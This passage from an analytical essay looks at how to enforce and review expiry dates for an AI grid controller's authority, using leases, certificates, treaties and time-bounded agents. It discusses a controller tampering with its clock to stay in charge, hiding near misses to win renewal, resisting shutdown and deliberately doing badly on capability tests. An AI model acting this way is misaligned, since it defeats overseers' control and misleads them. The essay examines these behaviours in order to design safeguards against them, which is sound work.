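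The operator should also have the verifier check the controller against the fallback well before the deadline. If the operator waited until the talks had failed, it might discover on 1 January that the controller could not meet 1 in 150, and it could then lawfully use only the backup.

For the grid, a sensible order might be one automatic three-month extension in case the evidence is late, then the fallback for a year, then the old limit. If the parties can't agree on a fallback in 2027, they would do better to keep the old limit than let it lapse. Households would then stay protected during the talks, even if the operator was in no hurry to finish them.

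## How can an AI system enforce an expiry date?

When the grid agreement's term ends at midnight on 31 December 2030, software or equipment has to carry out the default the parties chose. Computer scientists faced a small version of this problem in the 1980s, when they needed permissions that would end on time even if the network had failed.

### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses how to stop computers from using outdated copies of shared files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but someone may change the original on the server. The server could block a change until every workstation with a copy had approved it, but if one of them had crashed, the server would wait forever.

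A lease puts a time limit on the promise. It gives its holder certain rights for a set period, and those rights end unless the holder renews them. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation uses a program for preparing documents:

1. The workstation fetches the program from the server and receives a lease of ten seconds. During that time nobody may change the program without the workstation's approval.
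2. Five seconds later, the workstation runs the program again from its own copy, without contacting the server.
3. Once the ten seconds are over, the workstation must renew the lease before it uses its copy again. If the program has changed, the server sends the new version.
4. When someone wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease runs out and then installs the new version.

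A lost connection therefore delays a change by at most ten seconds. It cannot extend the lease, because the holder has to get a message through to renew it.

A lease works well for a permission. If the grid controller holds its authority as a lease and its link to the regulator fails, the authority runs out and a backup takes over. But if the blackout limit were also a lease, cutting that link would free the controller from the limit. The limit should stay in the controller's software until the controller receives a replacement digitally signed by the parties.

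Leases also depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's clock runs slow, the server may allow a change while the workstation still relies on its old copy. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The two clocks do not have to show the same time, as long as there is a known bound on how fast they drift apart and the server states the lease as a duration.

The holder must also stop slightly early. Gray and Cheriton subtract the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error from the lease. If a 60-second lease takes one second to reach the grid controller and the clocks may differ by two seconds, the controller has to stop after 57 seconds.

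Gray and Cheriton designed leases to handle machines that crash or lose messages, not machines that deliberately break the rules. A capable AI controller might tamper with its clock if its training had rewarded it for staying in charge. The power stations and switches should therefore keep their own clocks and reject any command without a current lease, so that the lease ends on time even if the controller ignores it.

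The parties could combine a long permission with a short lease. They would permit the controller to run until the end of 2030, and a server would renew the controller's lease every minute until then. If the controller stopped responding in June 2029, the backup could take over within about a minute, and nobody would have to reopen the agreement. The server can renew the lease without judgement, provided that only the parties can change the final date.

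Gray and Cheriton had already noticed a drawback of automatic renewal. A workstation can save time by renewing its leases before it needs them, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files nobody is using.

### Web certificates

A web certificate confirms that a website's encryption key belongs to whoever controls the site's domain name. A certificate authority issues it for a limited period. Browsers check the expiry date and warn users if it has passed, so the site's owner can't simply ignore it.

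However, owners sometimes forget to renew certificates. In December 2018, millions of O2 mobile customers in Britain lost their data service for most of a day because a certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired. It failed in the same way as a website's certificate, stopping the network without anyone having decided that it should stop.

The industry has nevertheless chosen much shorter terms. In *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained. The maximum falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Stanford's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* describes certificates that last one day less than the current maximum, presumably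 as a safety margin.

The main reason for the change is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued. If the domain later changes owners, the previous owner could use the old certificate to impersonate the site. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate early, but someone has to notice the problem, the authority has to act, and browsers have to check for the revocation through services that are often slow or unavailable. The Forum calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison, because browsers enforce them without any of these steps. Jefferson made a similar argument for preferring expiry to repeal.

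Short terms make manual renewal impractical. A company with 500 certificates now on 398-day terms would go from about 460 renewals a year to nearly 3,900. The Forum expects more companies to automate renewal and sees this as a side benefit, though it admits that automation is "not a panacea". A renewal program can break without anyone noticing until the certificate expires.

Automatic renewal can still include a real check. Before renewing a website's certificate, the certificate authority makes the site's software prove that it controls the domain, which is the main fact the certificate certifies. The authority doesn't check whether the site is fraudulent or whether the company still needs it. Similarly, software could confirm every month that the grid controller has a valid proof, but not that households still accept a yearly blackout risk of 1 in 100.

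The ballot also cuts how long an authority can reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. This matters as much as the shorter term, because an authority could previously issue a 398-day certificate using a check that was already 398 days old. The evidence could then be 796 days old by the certificate's last day. Under the new rules, the maximum will be 57 days. If the grid's verifier issued 47-day proofs but relied on a year-old comparison of the world model with the real grid, that evidence could be 412 days old when a proof expired.

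### Ethereum and Zcash

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly. Until 2022 it depended on miners, who competed to solve puzzles for the right to add each block of transactions. Its developers planned to replace mining but worried that some miners would continue anyway. They therefore added a "difficulty bomb" to the software, which after a certain point would make the puzzles exponentially harder until mining became impractical.

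The new system took much longer to build than the developers had hoped, so they repeatedly released upgrades that postponed the bomb. This was sensible, since the network would otherwise have become extremely slow with nothing to replace it. But the deadline could not make the new system ready, and the developers it was meant to hurry could postpone it if the people running the network cooperated. The bomb was more useful for keeping software up to date, because even people who wanted to keep the old system running had to install each upgrade.

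The developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, built a stricter limit into their original software, zcashd. Each release stops working after a set period, and users must then install a newer one. Outdated versions with known faults therefore fall out of use fairly quickly. But a determined user can remove the limit, because the source code is public.

Zcash's halt forces people to replace their software, but they can install the next release without evaluating it, perhaps automatically, and leave that judgement to the developers. Similarly, if the grid controller stopped every few months until the operator installed an update, the company that wrote the updates would largely decide how the grid ran. The agreement should therefore require the verifier to approve each update before it can extend the controller's permission.

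### Agents that stop on time

Leases and certificates work because other machines stop accepting them after the deadline. Dalrymple has also tried to design AI agents that have no reason to resist stopping. Before ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme, he outlined a more ambitious plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad. People would agree on a specification, AI systems would help them build a world model, and a verified top-level agent would delegate tasks to narrower ones.

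In a comment on a related post, David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote that the top-level agents would run for a matter of days before human operators deliberated about redeploying them. The narrower agents would have much tighter time limits, and the top-level agent would decide automatically whether to redeploy them. Humans would thus decide only the few renewals that matter most. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives the examples of a week for the top-level agents and a minute for the narrower ones. Dalrymple does not seem to have settled on a term, since his draft also mentions a limit of several decades for the top-level agent.

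Developers would build the time limits into the agents' training. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to earn as much reward as possible. Designers often count reward over an unlimited future and give later reward slightly less weight. If the grid controller earned 1 point an hour, and each hour counted for 0.9999 as much as the hour before, its weighted rewards would total 10,000 points. It would lose nearly all of them if the operator switched it off tonight, so even a small chance of preventing the shutdown would be worth a lot of effort.

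A time-bounded objective doesn't count anything that happens after the deadline, so the agent gains nothing by running longer. Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that also turns negative if the agent has not moved gracefully into a shutdown state in time. This penalty must be larger than any reward the agent could get by staying on.

For example, suppose the controller's term is one week and it earns between 0 and 1 point an hour, so at most 168 points. The penalty for running past the deadline is 168 × C points. If the controller runs past the deadline with probability q, its expected score is at most 168 − 168Cq points, which is negative when q is above 1/C. Stopping for certain is then better, because it earns at least 0. With a C of 1,000, the best possible controller would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of running past its deadline each week, as long as it has some reliable way to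 stop.

Dalrymple thinks that pausing an agent while people decide whether to continue it can work if the pause blocks "anticipatory gradient flows", through which training on the agent's later behaviour would shape its earlier behaviour. Gradients are the signals that a training process uses to adjust an agent. Suppose the grid controller hides its near misses this week, so the staff approve it for another week, in which it earns more reward. If the training process credits this week's decisions with next week's reward, the controller learns to hide near misses. To prevent this, the process must not credit decisions made before the pause with reward earned after it.

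Cutting off the gradient does not remove every pressure of this kind. If the operator tests twenty versions of the controller and keeps the one with the fewest reported near misses, it may select a version good at hiding them. Reviewers would need evidence the controller can't alter, such as readings from separate sensors.

A trained agent may also pursue something other than the objective its developers gave it, which researchers call an inner alignment failure. Dalrymple relies on formal verification to rule this out before deployment. He believes an agent without such a failure would have no reason to bypass the timer or persuade people to keep it running. Other agents could still give it a reason, for example by offering it help today in return for something that benefits them after the deadline.

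A timer also gives an agent no reason to accept an early stop. If the controller were stopped on Wednesday for a review after an accident, it would lose the reward it could have earned by Sunday. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes a different kind of training that might help, by producing agents with no preference between being stopped at one time and at another. They could still prefer one outcome to another when both last equally long. Such an agent would not give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown, and its designers would make sure that doing either always required giving something up. To train it, they would reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length.

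An AI system that is indifferent to what happens after its deadline can also be dangerous. A grid controller whose reward stops at midnight has no incentive to leave the batteries charged or the transformers cool for the hours that follow. The safety specification therefore has to set requirements for the grid's state at the deadline, such as enough battery charge to last until morning.

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his draft saying that his thesis for ARIA had made it "largely outdated". He had given the plan only about a 30 per cent chance of working in time. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes limited deployments, along with a backup for when they end.

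### Handing over the grid

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) designed such a backup for a microgrid, a small local power network. Their system has a neural network that runs the grid well but has no safety guarantee, a simpler "baseline" controller that they proved safe, and a decision module that switches between the two.

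The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function that defines a set of safe states that the grid cannot leave while the baseline controller is in charge. The module uses this function and its rates of change to calculate when it must switch to the baseline controller to keep the grid safe. Damare and colleagues report that the switching conditions were not overly cautious and that the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. A national grid is far larger, and engineers would have to prove separately that a backup controller keeps it safe.

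The module switches controllers when the grid gets close to danger, whereas an expiry date requires a switch at a fixed time, whatever state the grid is in. If the AI controller has loaded the lines heavily at 23:59, the backup may have no safe way to take over at midnight. The AI controller must therefore prepare the grid and hand it over before its own authority ends. On the last night of 2030, this might go as follows:

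1. At 22:00 the AI controller checks whether it has received a signed renewal. If not, it begins to reduce the load on the busiest lines and charge the batteries.
2. At 23:00 the backup starts to calculate commands without sending them, so that the staff can see whether it is working properly.
3. At 23:30 the decision module confirms that the backup can keep the grid safe from its present state, and gives it control.
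4. Until midnight the AI controller still has permission to run, so the staff can return control to it if the backup fails.
5. From midnight the power stations and switches reject the AI controller's commands.

The equipment should never accept commands from both controllers at once. At 23:30 the AI controller gives up its one-minute lease and the backup receives its own. If the AI controller has stopped responding, the backup waits for the lease to run out, as Gray and Cheriton's server did. The backup and the decision module should also run on separate hardware, or at least in a part of the computer that the AI controller cannot alter.

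If the grid is not ready at 23:30, the staff have half an hour to intervene. The parties should decide in advance what happens if it is still not ready at midnight, because cutting off the AI controller then could cause a blackout. They could let the equipment accept the controller's commands for another 15 minutes. But they should allow only one extension, because an operator could otherwise keep the controller running by making sure the grid was never ready.

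### Tasks that begin under an old version

The parties may also replace a specification while the controller is in the middle of a task. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies rules of the form "when A happens, B must follow within a set time". An AI system proposes revisions to these rules, and a revision takes effect only if separate software, called a governor, approves it. Otherwise, the old version stays in force.

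The governor automates part of the judgement that a review would otherwise require, but it cannot rely on a revision's average success. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 line alarms concern lines that supply hospitals. A revised rule that worked for every other alarm but failed for all 20 would still succeed 98 per cent of the time. In Lanotte's method, the designers therefore mark some cases and requirements as protected. No revision can remove them, and the governor tests the protected cases separately. Separate testing can be slow, because collecting 200 hospital alarms would take about 10,000 alarms in total. Lanotte has tried the method only on synthetic data.

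Under what Lanotte calls origin-version semantics, the monitoring software judges each obligation by the version of the specification in force when the obligation began. For example, the grid's old specification might give the controller ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line, while a new one that starts at midnight allows five. If a line overloads at 23:56 and the controller relieves it at 00:04, the controller has met the old deadline of 00:06. If the software applied the new version instead, the deadline would be 00:01, and the controller would have broken a rule that did not apply when the overload began.

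The opposite change could excuse a real violation. If the old specification allowed five minutes and the new one ten, a controller that took eight would be late under the version it started with but on time under the new one. An operator that could choose when the new version took effect might use that choice to erase its failures. Lanotte gives a formal counterexample in which two systems observe the same events, but one passes and the other fails only because a revision took effect in between. Success rates then no longer measure how well a rule works, since they also depend on when people changed it.

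Origin-version semantics keeps the controller on lax terms only briefly. In Lanotte's system, every reading that shows an overload creates its own obligation. If the line is still overloaded at midnight, the midnight reading creates an obligation under the new, stricter version, with a deadline of 00:05. The controller meets both this deadline and the old one by relieving the line at 00:04.

The same principle can apply when a specification lapses or a controller loses its permission, although Lanotte does not discuss either case. An overload that began at 23:56 still needs relief by 00:06, even if no limit applies after midnight. A backup that takes over should receive a list of unfinished tasks with their original deadlines. Otherwise the AI controller would leave the job undone when its authority ended, and the backup might have no record that it had been started.

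## How long should a term last, and what should bring a review forward?

Equipment can enforce an expiry date to the second, but the parties still have to choose the date. A long term for the grid agreement keeps the old proof and the old limit in use while the grid changes, but a short term gives the parties more renewal deadlines to miss.

### How quickly a guarantee weakens

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which ε is the highest chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, can also produce a term. The parties can choose the probability of safety they want and solve for n, the number of steps:

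n = ln(target) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

With an ε of one in a million and a target of 99 per cent, n is about 10,050 steps. That is about 14 months for a controller that takes one step an hour, a week at one step a minute, and less than three hours at one step a second.

Faster controllers don't necessarily need shorter terms. A model that goes wrong once in a million minutes does so 60 times as often as one that goes wrong once in a million hours, so engineers have to estimate ε for the step they use. They will also struggle to show that ε is as low as one in a million. To be 95 per cent confident of that from records alone, they would need about three million steps without an error, which would take nearly six years at one step a minute. In practice, ε will rest partly on judgement, so the formula is a better guide to how a guarantee weakens than to the exact day it should end.

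A shorter term doesn't stop this decline if the verifier only reruns the proof and doesn't examine the model. After a year at one step a minute, the chance that the model is still right may be as low as 59 per cent, but a verifier that reran the proof every week would still report 99 per cent for the next seven days.

Comparing the model with the grid's records every week would also leave the chance of at least one fault during the year at about 41 per cent. But if the engineers caught and corrected every fault, each would last at most a week instead of up to a year.

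### What each renewal costs

Suppose the parties manage to renew the blackout limit on time with a probability of 0.95. Over ten independent renewals, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With four-year terms it takes 40 years to reach ten renewals, and with one-year terms it takes ten. Over a fixed period of 12 years, the length of the term makes a large difference:

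| Term | Renewals in 12 years | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 3 | 14 per cent |
| Two years | 6 | 26 per cent |
| One year | 12 | 46 per cent |
| Three months | 48 | 91 per cent |

Real renewals are not independent, because parties who disagree at one deadline often still disagree at the next, as Congress did when it let the law on sharing cyber threats lapse twice in about four months. Lapses would therefore cluster in some agreements, while others would avoid them altogether. Software can make renewing a proof almost as reliable as renewing a web certificate, but it can't make a negotiation that reliable.

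Harris and Holmstrom's *On the Duration of Agreements* (1987) models a borrower and a lender who could deal with each other indefinitely. It shows that the cost of acquiring information can explain why the two sign contracts that cover several periods but have a limited length. Investigating the borrower every month would waste money, but the lender still needs to do it again at some point.

The grid's parties face a similar trade-off, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose a full review costs £2 million, including the talks that follow. Just after a review the limit suits conditions perfectly. It then suits them less and less, at a cost that rises by £1 million a year for every year since the review. With T years between reviews, the average yearly cost in millions of pounds is:

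2/T + T/2

This comes to £2.5 million with one year between reviews, £2 million with two and £2.5 million with four. Two years is best, but any interval from one year to four costs at most a quarter more, so the parties needn't argue long over the exact number. In general, the best interval is √(2C/g), where C is the cost of a review and g is how fast the cost of an outdated limit grows. The parties should therefore hold reviews half as often if each costs four times as much, and twice as often if conditions change four times as fast.

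The risk of a lapse adds to the cost of each renewal. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the talks fail and the limit lapses, and a lapse would do £120 million of damage on average, each renewal costs another £6 million. The best interval then doubles to four years. If the old limit continues when talks fail, the parties avoid that extra cost and can afford a review every two years. They can therefore review a limit often if it rarely or never expires.

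### How long governments bind themselves

Governments choose how long a commitment will last whenever they sign a treaty. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty register, dated 1925 to 2004, on economics, the environment, human rights or security. Most have an end date. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports a share of over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

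In a working paper with the same title, Koremenos (2009) explains how she built the sample. One team judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded its provisions, so that an end date would not influence the judgement about the problem. At least two people coded each agreement separately. A renegotiated agreement counts as a new one, but an extended agreement counts only once. The sample can therefore show how often governments write end dates into agreements, but not how often they renew agreements before they expire.

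In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that governments use end dates more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when end dates are more burdensome. About 60 per cent of the agreements in the study involved high uncertainty, either because outside events could change who gained from them or because nobody knew how they would work in practice. The findings fit the trade-off between the burden of reviewing and the harm of being out of date.

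The 1962 International Coffee Agreement is Koremenos's main example of an end date that made cooperation possible. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Both sides could accept quotas that would last only a few years. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. She thinks the United States would quite likely have refused to join a coffee cartel with no end date.

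She also argues that a permanent treaty can be a shallow commitment. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date, but in her view it arguably demanded less change from governments than the coffee quotas did. This is a useful warning against judging an AI agreement by how long it lasts. But governments could correct a bad coffee quota in the next agreement, whereas they could not undo a disaster that happened after a safety limit lapsed. Her statistics show where governments choose end dates, but they don't prove that end dates made the agreements work better.

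End dates seem to speed up the first negotiation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argued that when governments expect an agreement to last, they find it easier to enforce but bargain harder over its terms, because the terms will bind them for longer. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. Some of the difference may arise because governments put end dates on simpler agreements. If each renewal took as long as the first talks, a single renewal would use up the time saved.

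### Enough time to learn something

A term can also be too short for anyone to learn from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier model by Koremenos, finds that states want limited terms and renegotiation more when they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains. But renegotiation is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement ("noise"), because the parties learn little from watching them.

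Large blackouts are so rare that whether one happens in a given term is almost entirely chance. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, the grid has a 96 per cent chance of getting through a four-year term without one, and if the risk is 4 in 100, the chance is still 85 per cent. A term without a large blackout is therefore very weak evidence that the controller has met its limit.

Near misses are more informative, but they take time to accumulate. Suppose a sound controller has three a year on average, and they occur independently. By chance, it would have six or more in about one year out of twelve, but 24 or more in only about one out of 700 four-year terms. A doubled rate would therefore stand out after four years but could easily be mistaken for chance after one. The parties could shorten the wait by recording smaller faults, such as brief overloads, as long as those predict blackouts.

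Reviews of some limits have to wait for new research rather than for accumulated records. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that caps the monthly risk of losing control of frontier AI. In its numerical scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to that research, it would need about 17 months to reduce the danger enough, so a one-year term would end before there could be evidence for allowing the model. The scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the real period could be far longer or shorter.

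### Dates and triggers

The parties can also agree that certain events will trigger a review. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that governments renegotiate investment treaties when they learn something new about the legal and political consequences of what they signed. A review trigger obliges the parties to reconsider the terms when such information emerges, even if one party prefers to keep them.

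Gan's model helps show where dates work better than triggers. It separates "state hazard", which builds up every month a system operates, from "step hazard", which comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the gain arrives. A state hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, even if the system never changes.

A calendar date suits state hazard because both depend on time. But if a developer made two years' progress in six months, a yearly review could arrive after all the new danger had appeared. A trigger tied to capability would start a review during those six months, though it would not start one if the developer ran the same system unchanged for five years. The grid has both kinds of danger. Its lines age and its customers buy heat pumps whether or not the controller changes, and a new controller can introduce faults overnight.

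Dates are also much easier to apply than triggers, since everyone can agree on whether 31 December has arrived. To apply a trigger, someone has to notice the event, report it and show that it meets the definition.

### When aviation rechecks its software

DO-330 is an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use when they certify aircraft software. A tool has to qualify before they can rely on it, and some changes cost it that status. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, draws on a guide by Pothon and colleagues to describe three cases:

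- If nothing has changed, including the tool's version, its requirements and the environment it runs in, the old qualification stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands as long as the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it. An impact analysis determines how much of the old evidence still counts.

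Zietsman argues that the size of a change matters less than whether it alters the link between the tool's output and what the certification is meant to establish. A one-line update to the grid controller might weaken the proof that it meets the blackout limit, while a move to a new control room might not affect the proof. If a large data centre connected to the grid, the operator would have to show that the old world model still applied, without the regulator first having to show that it didn't.

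Zietsman concludes that aviation treats invalidity as the default, and he wants the same for the documents that govern AI systems. In his account, a qualification becomes invalid by default once something has changed, but it continues with no end date while nothing appears to have changed, so the rule depends on someone noticing the change. A company can closely track the computers on which it runs a tool, but a grid operator can't watch every household that closely, so it would still need a calendar date.

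Zietsman proposes that every such document should name the events that end its validity, the longest it may go without a check, and the person who must start that check. He also suggests a trigger for failed assumptions, based on ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a reference table for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If a sensor degrades, the drone may be unsafe even if the network still matches the table. Zietsman admits that this trigger is less developed than the others.

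He scored 34 files that tell AI systems how to behave, and none stated a date or event that would require a review. He designed the scoring method himself and AI models applied it, but this matters less here because it is fairly easy to check whether a file contains such a condition. However, these files are working instructions, and their writers may simply change them when they stop working. An agreement between several parties is much harder to change and needs its review conditions in writing.

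Triggers can also specify what does not require a review. Zietsman cites the American Food and Drug Administration, which has manufacturers of medical AI set out in advance which changes they may make and which performance results would require a new submission. The grid's parties could likewise list routine updates that the operator may install without reopening the agreement.

The verifier might one day trigger a review itself. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that software should keep comparing an agent's world model with the agent's surroundings while it works. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier would request more data or a better model. For example, suppose new records raised the verifier's estimate of the grid's blackout risk from 0.7 to 0.9 per cent a year. The controller would still be within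 its limit of 1 per cent, but the engineers would know to examine the model before the risk exceeded that limit. Delgrange offers this as a research agenda and has not yet tested it.

### Missed and manipulated triggers

Suppose the agreement calls for a review after six near misses in a calendar year. As calculated above, a sound controller that averages three a year would trigger a review about one year in twelve. A controller whose average had doubled to six would trigger one in only 55 per cent of years, so the chance of missing the deterioration two years running is about 20 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms. A scheduled review every two years limits how long a missed problem can last.

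Triggers can also fail where there is little data. In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts the route is safe, but only because its data don't include the forklifts that drive there. The safety margin would look adequate until the robot met a forklift. A trigger should therefore bring a review forward when a system enters conditions its model barely covers, as well as when the measured margin shrinks.

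An operator that wants to avoid reviews can keep each event too small to trigger one. If a blackout counts only when it affects half a million homes, the operator can cut off 490,000 at a time. If a "more capable" controller requires a review, it can split one large upgrade into ten small ones. American agencies used similar tactics when they judged their own rules too minor for review under Section 610. Basing reviews on the total number of homes affected and upgrades installed since the last full review would make these tactics less useful, provided that someone other than the operator keeps the count.

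A capable AI system might avoid a trigger too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing can't easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. If a high score on a capability test starts a review, a system that training has rewarded for staying in use could learn to do badly on that test. The parties could add triggers that don't depend on the system's behaviour, such as the amount of computing power used to train it.

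Parties may also abuse triggers to reopen a settled agreement. The consumer groups could report every flickering light to renegotiate their bills. They would have much less reason to do so if a trigger started only a technical review and the limit stayed in force. If every review resets the calendar, the operator could also postpone the full review by asking for a narrow review of one substation shortly beforehand. Only a review of the whole limit should therefore reset the date.

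### The pace of AI progress

A suitable interval for the grid may be far too long for the most capable AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The table shows how much a horizon would grow between reviews at different rates of doubling:

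| Horizon doubles every | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that the length of the tasks AI models can do doubles every four months. A yearly review would then span three doublings, and a four-yearly review would span twelve. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do eight-hour tasks after a year and, after four years, tasks that take a person about two years of full-time work. The EU's AI Act has its general review every four years, so at that rate task length would grow 4,096-fold between reviews.

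Other evidence supports short intervals. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which would mean eight doublings in a four-year term. The AI Futures Project expects that developers working at full speed would need 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. If that is right, both could arrive within one four-year term. This forecast is a judgement about systems that nobody has built, so it is much weaker evidence than the record of computing power.

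Shorter intervals don't help if the reviewers use old evidence. The European Commission's first yearly assessment under the AI Act relied on incident reports covering a period that ended about a year before it was published. At one doubling every four months, evidence that old would be three doublings out of date when published. For frontier AI, faster data collection may help more than an extra review.

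A grid's controller may stay the same for years while general AI models improve. A longer time horizon in those models doesn't by itself make the grid more dangerous, but criminals could use better models to attack it, so the grid's world model might become outdated even if nobody changed the controller. The parties could agree to review only the security assumptions once the horizon has doubled three times. They would need another measure ready in case models became too good for the existing tests to measure.

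### A timetable for the grid

The proof, the limit and the agreement need different intervals. Engineers could compare the world model with the grid's records every week and let software renew the proof whenever the model passes. Staff could review the blackout limit every two years, or earlier after a trigger. If the parties want an expiry date, the agreement could expire every eight years, with a fallback limit in case they fail to renew it. If each renewal had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of needing the fallback at least once over 24 years would be about 14 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if the agreement expired every two years.

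The first review should come sooner than the rest, because the parties know least at the start. One year would be long enough to check whether the operator was recording near misses properly, though too short to judge their number. If that review went well, the parties could hold the next after two years and later ones after four, relying on triggers to prompt any earlier review. If the operator installed a substantially different grid controller, they would go back to one year, because much of what they had learned would be about the old controller.
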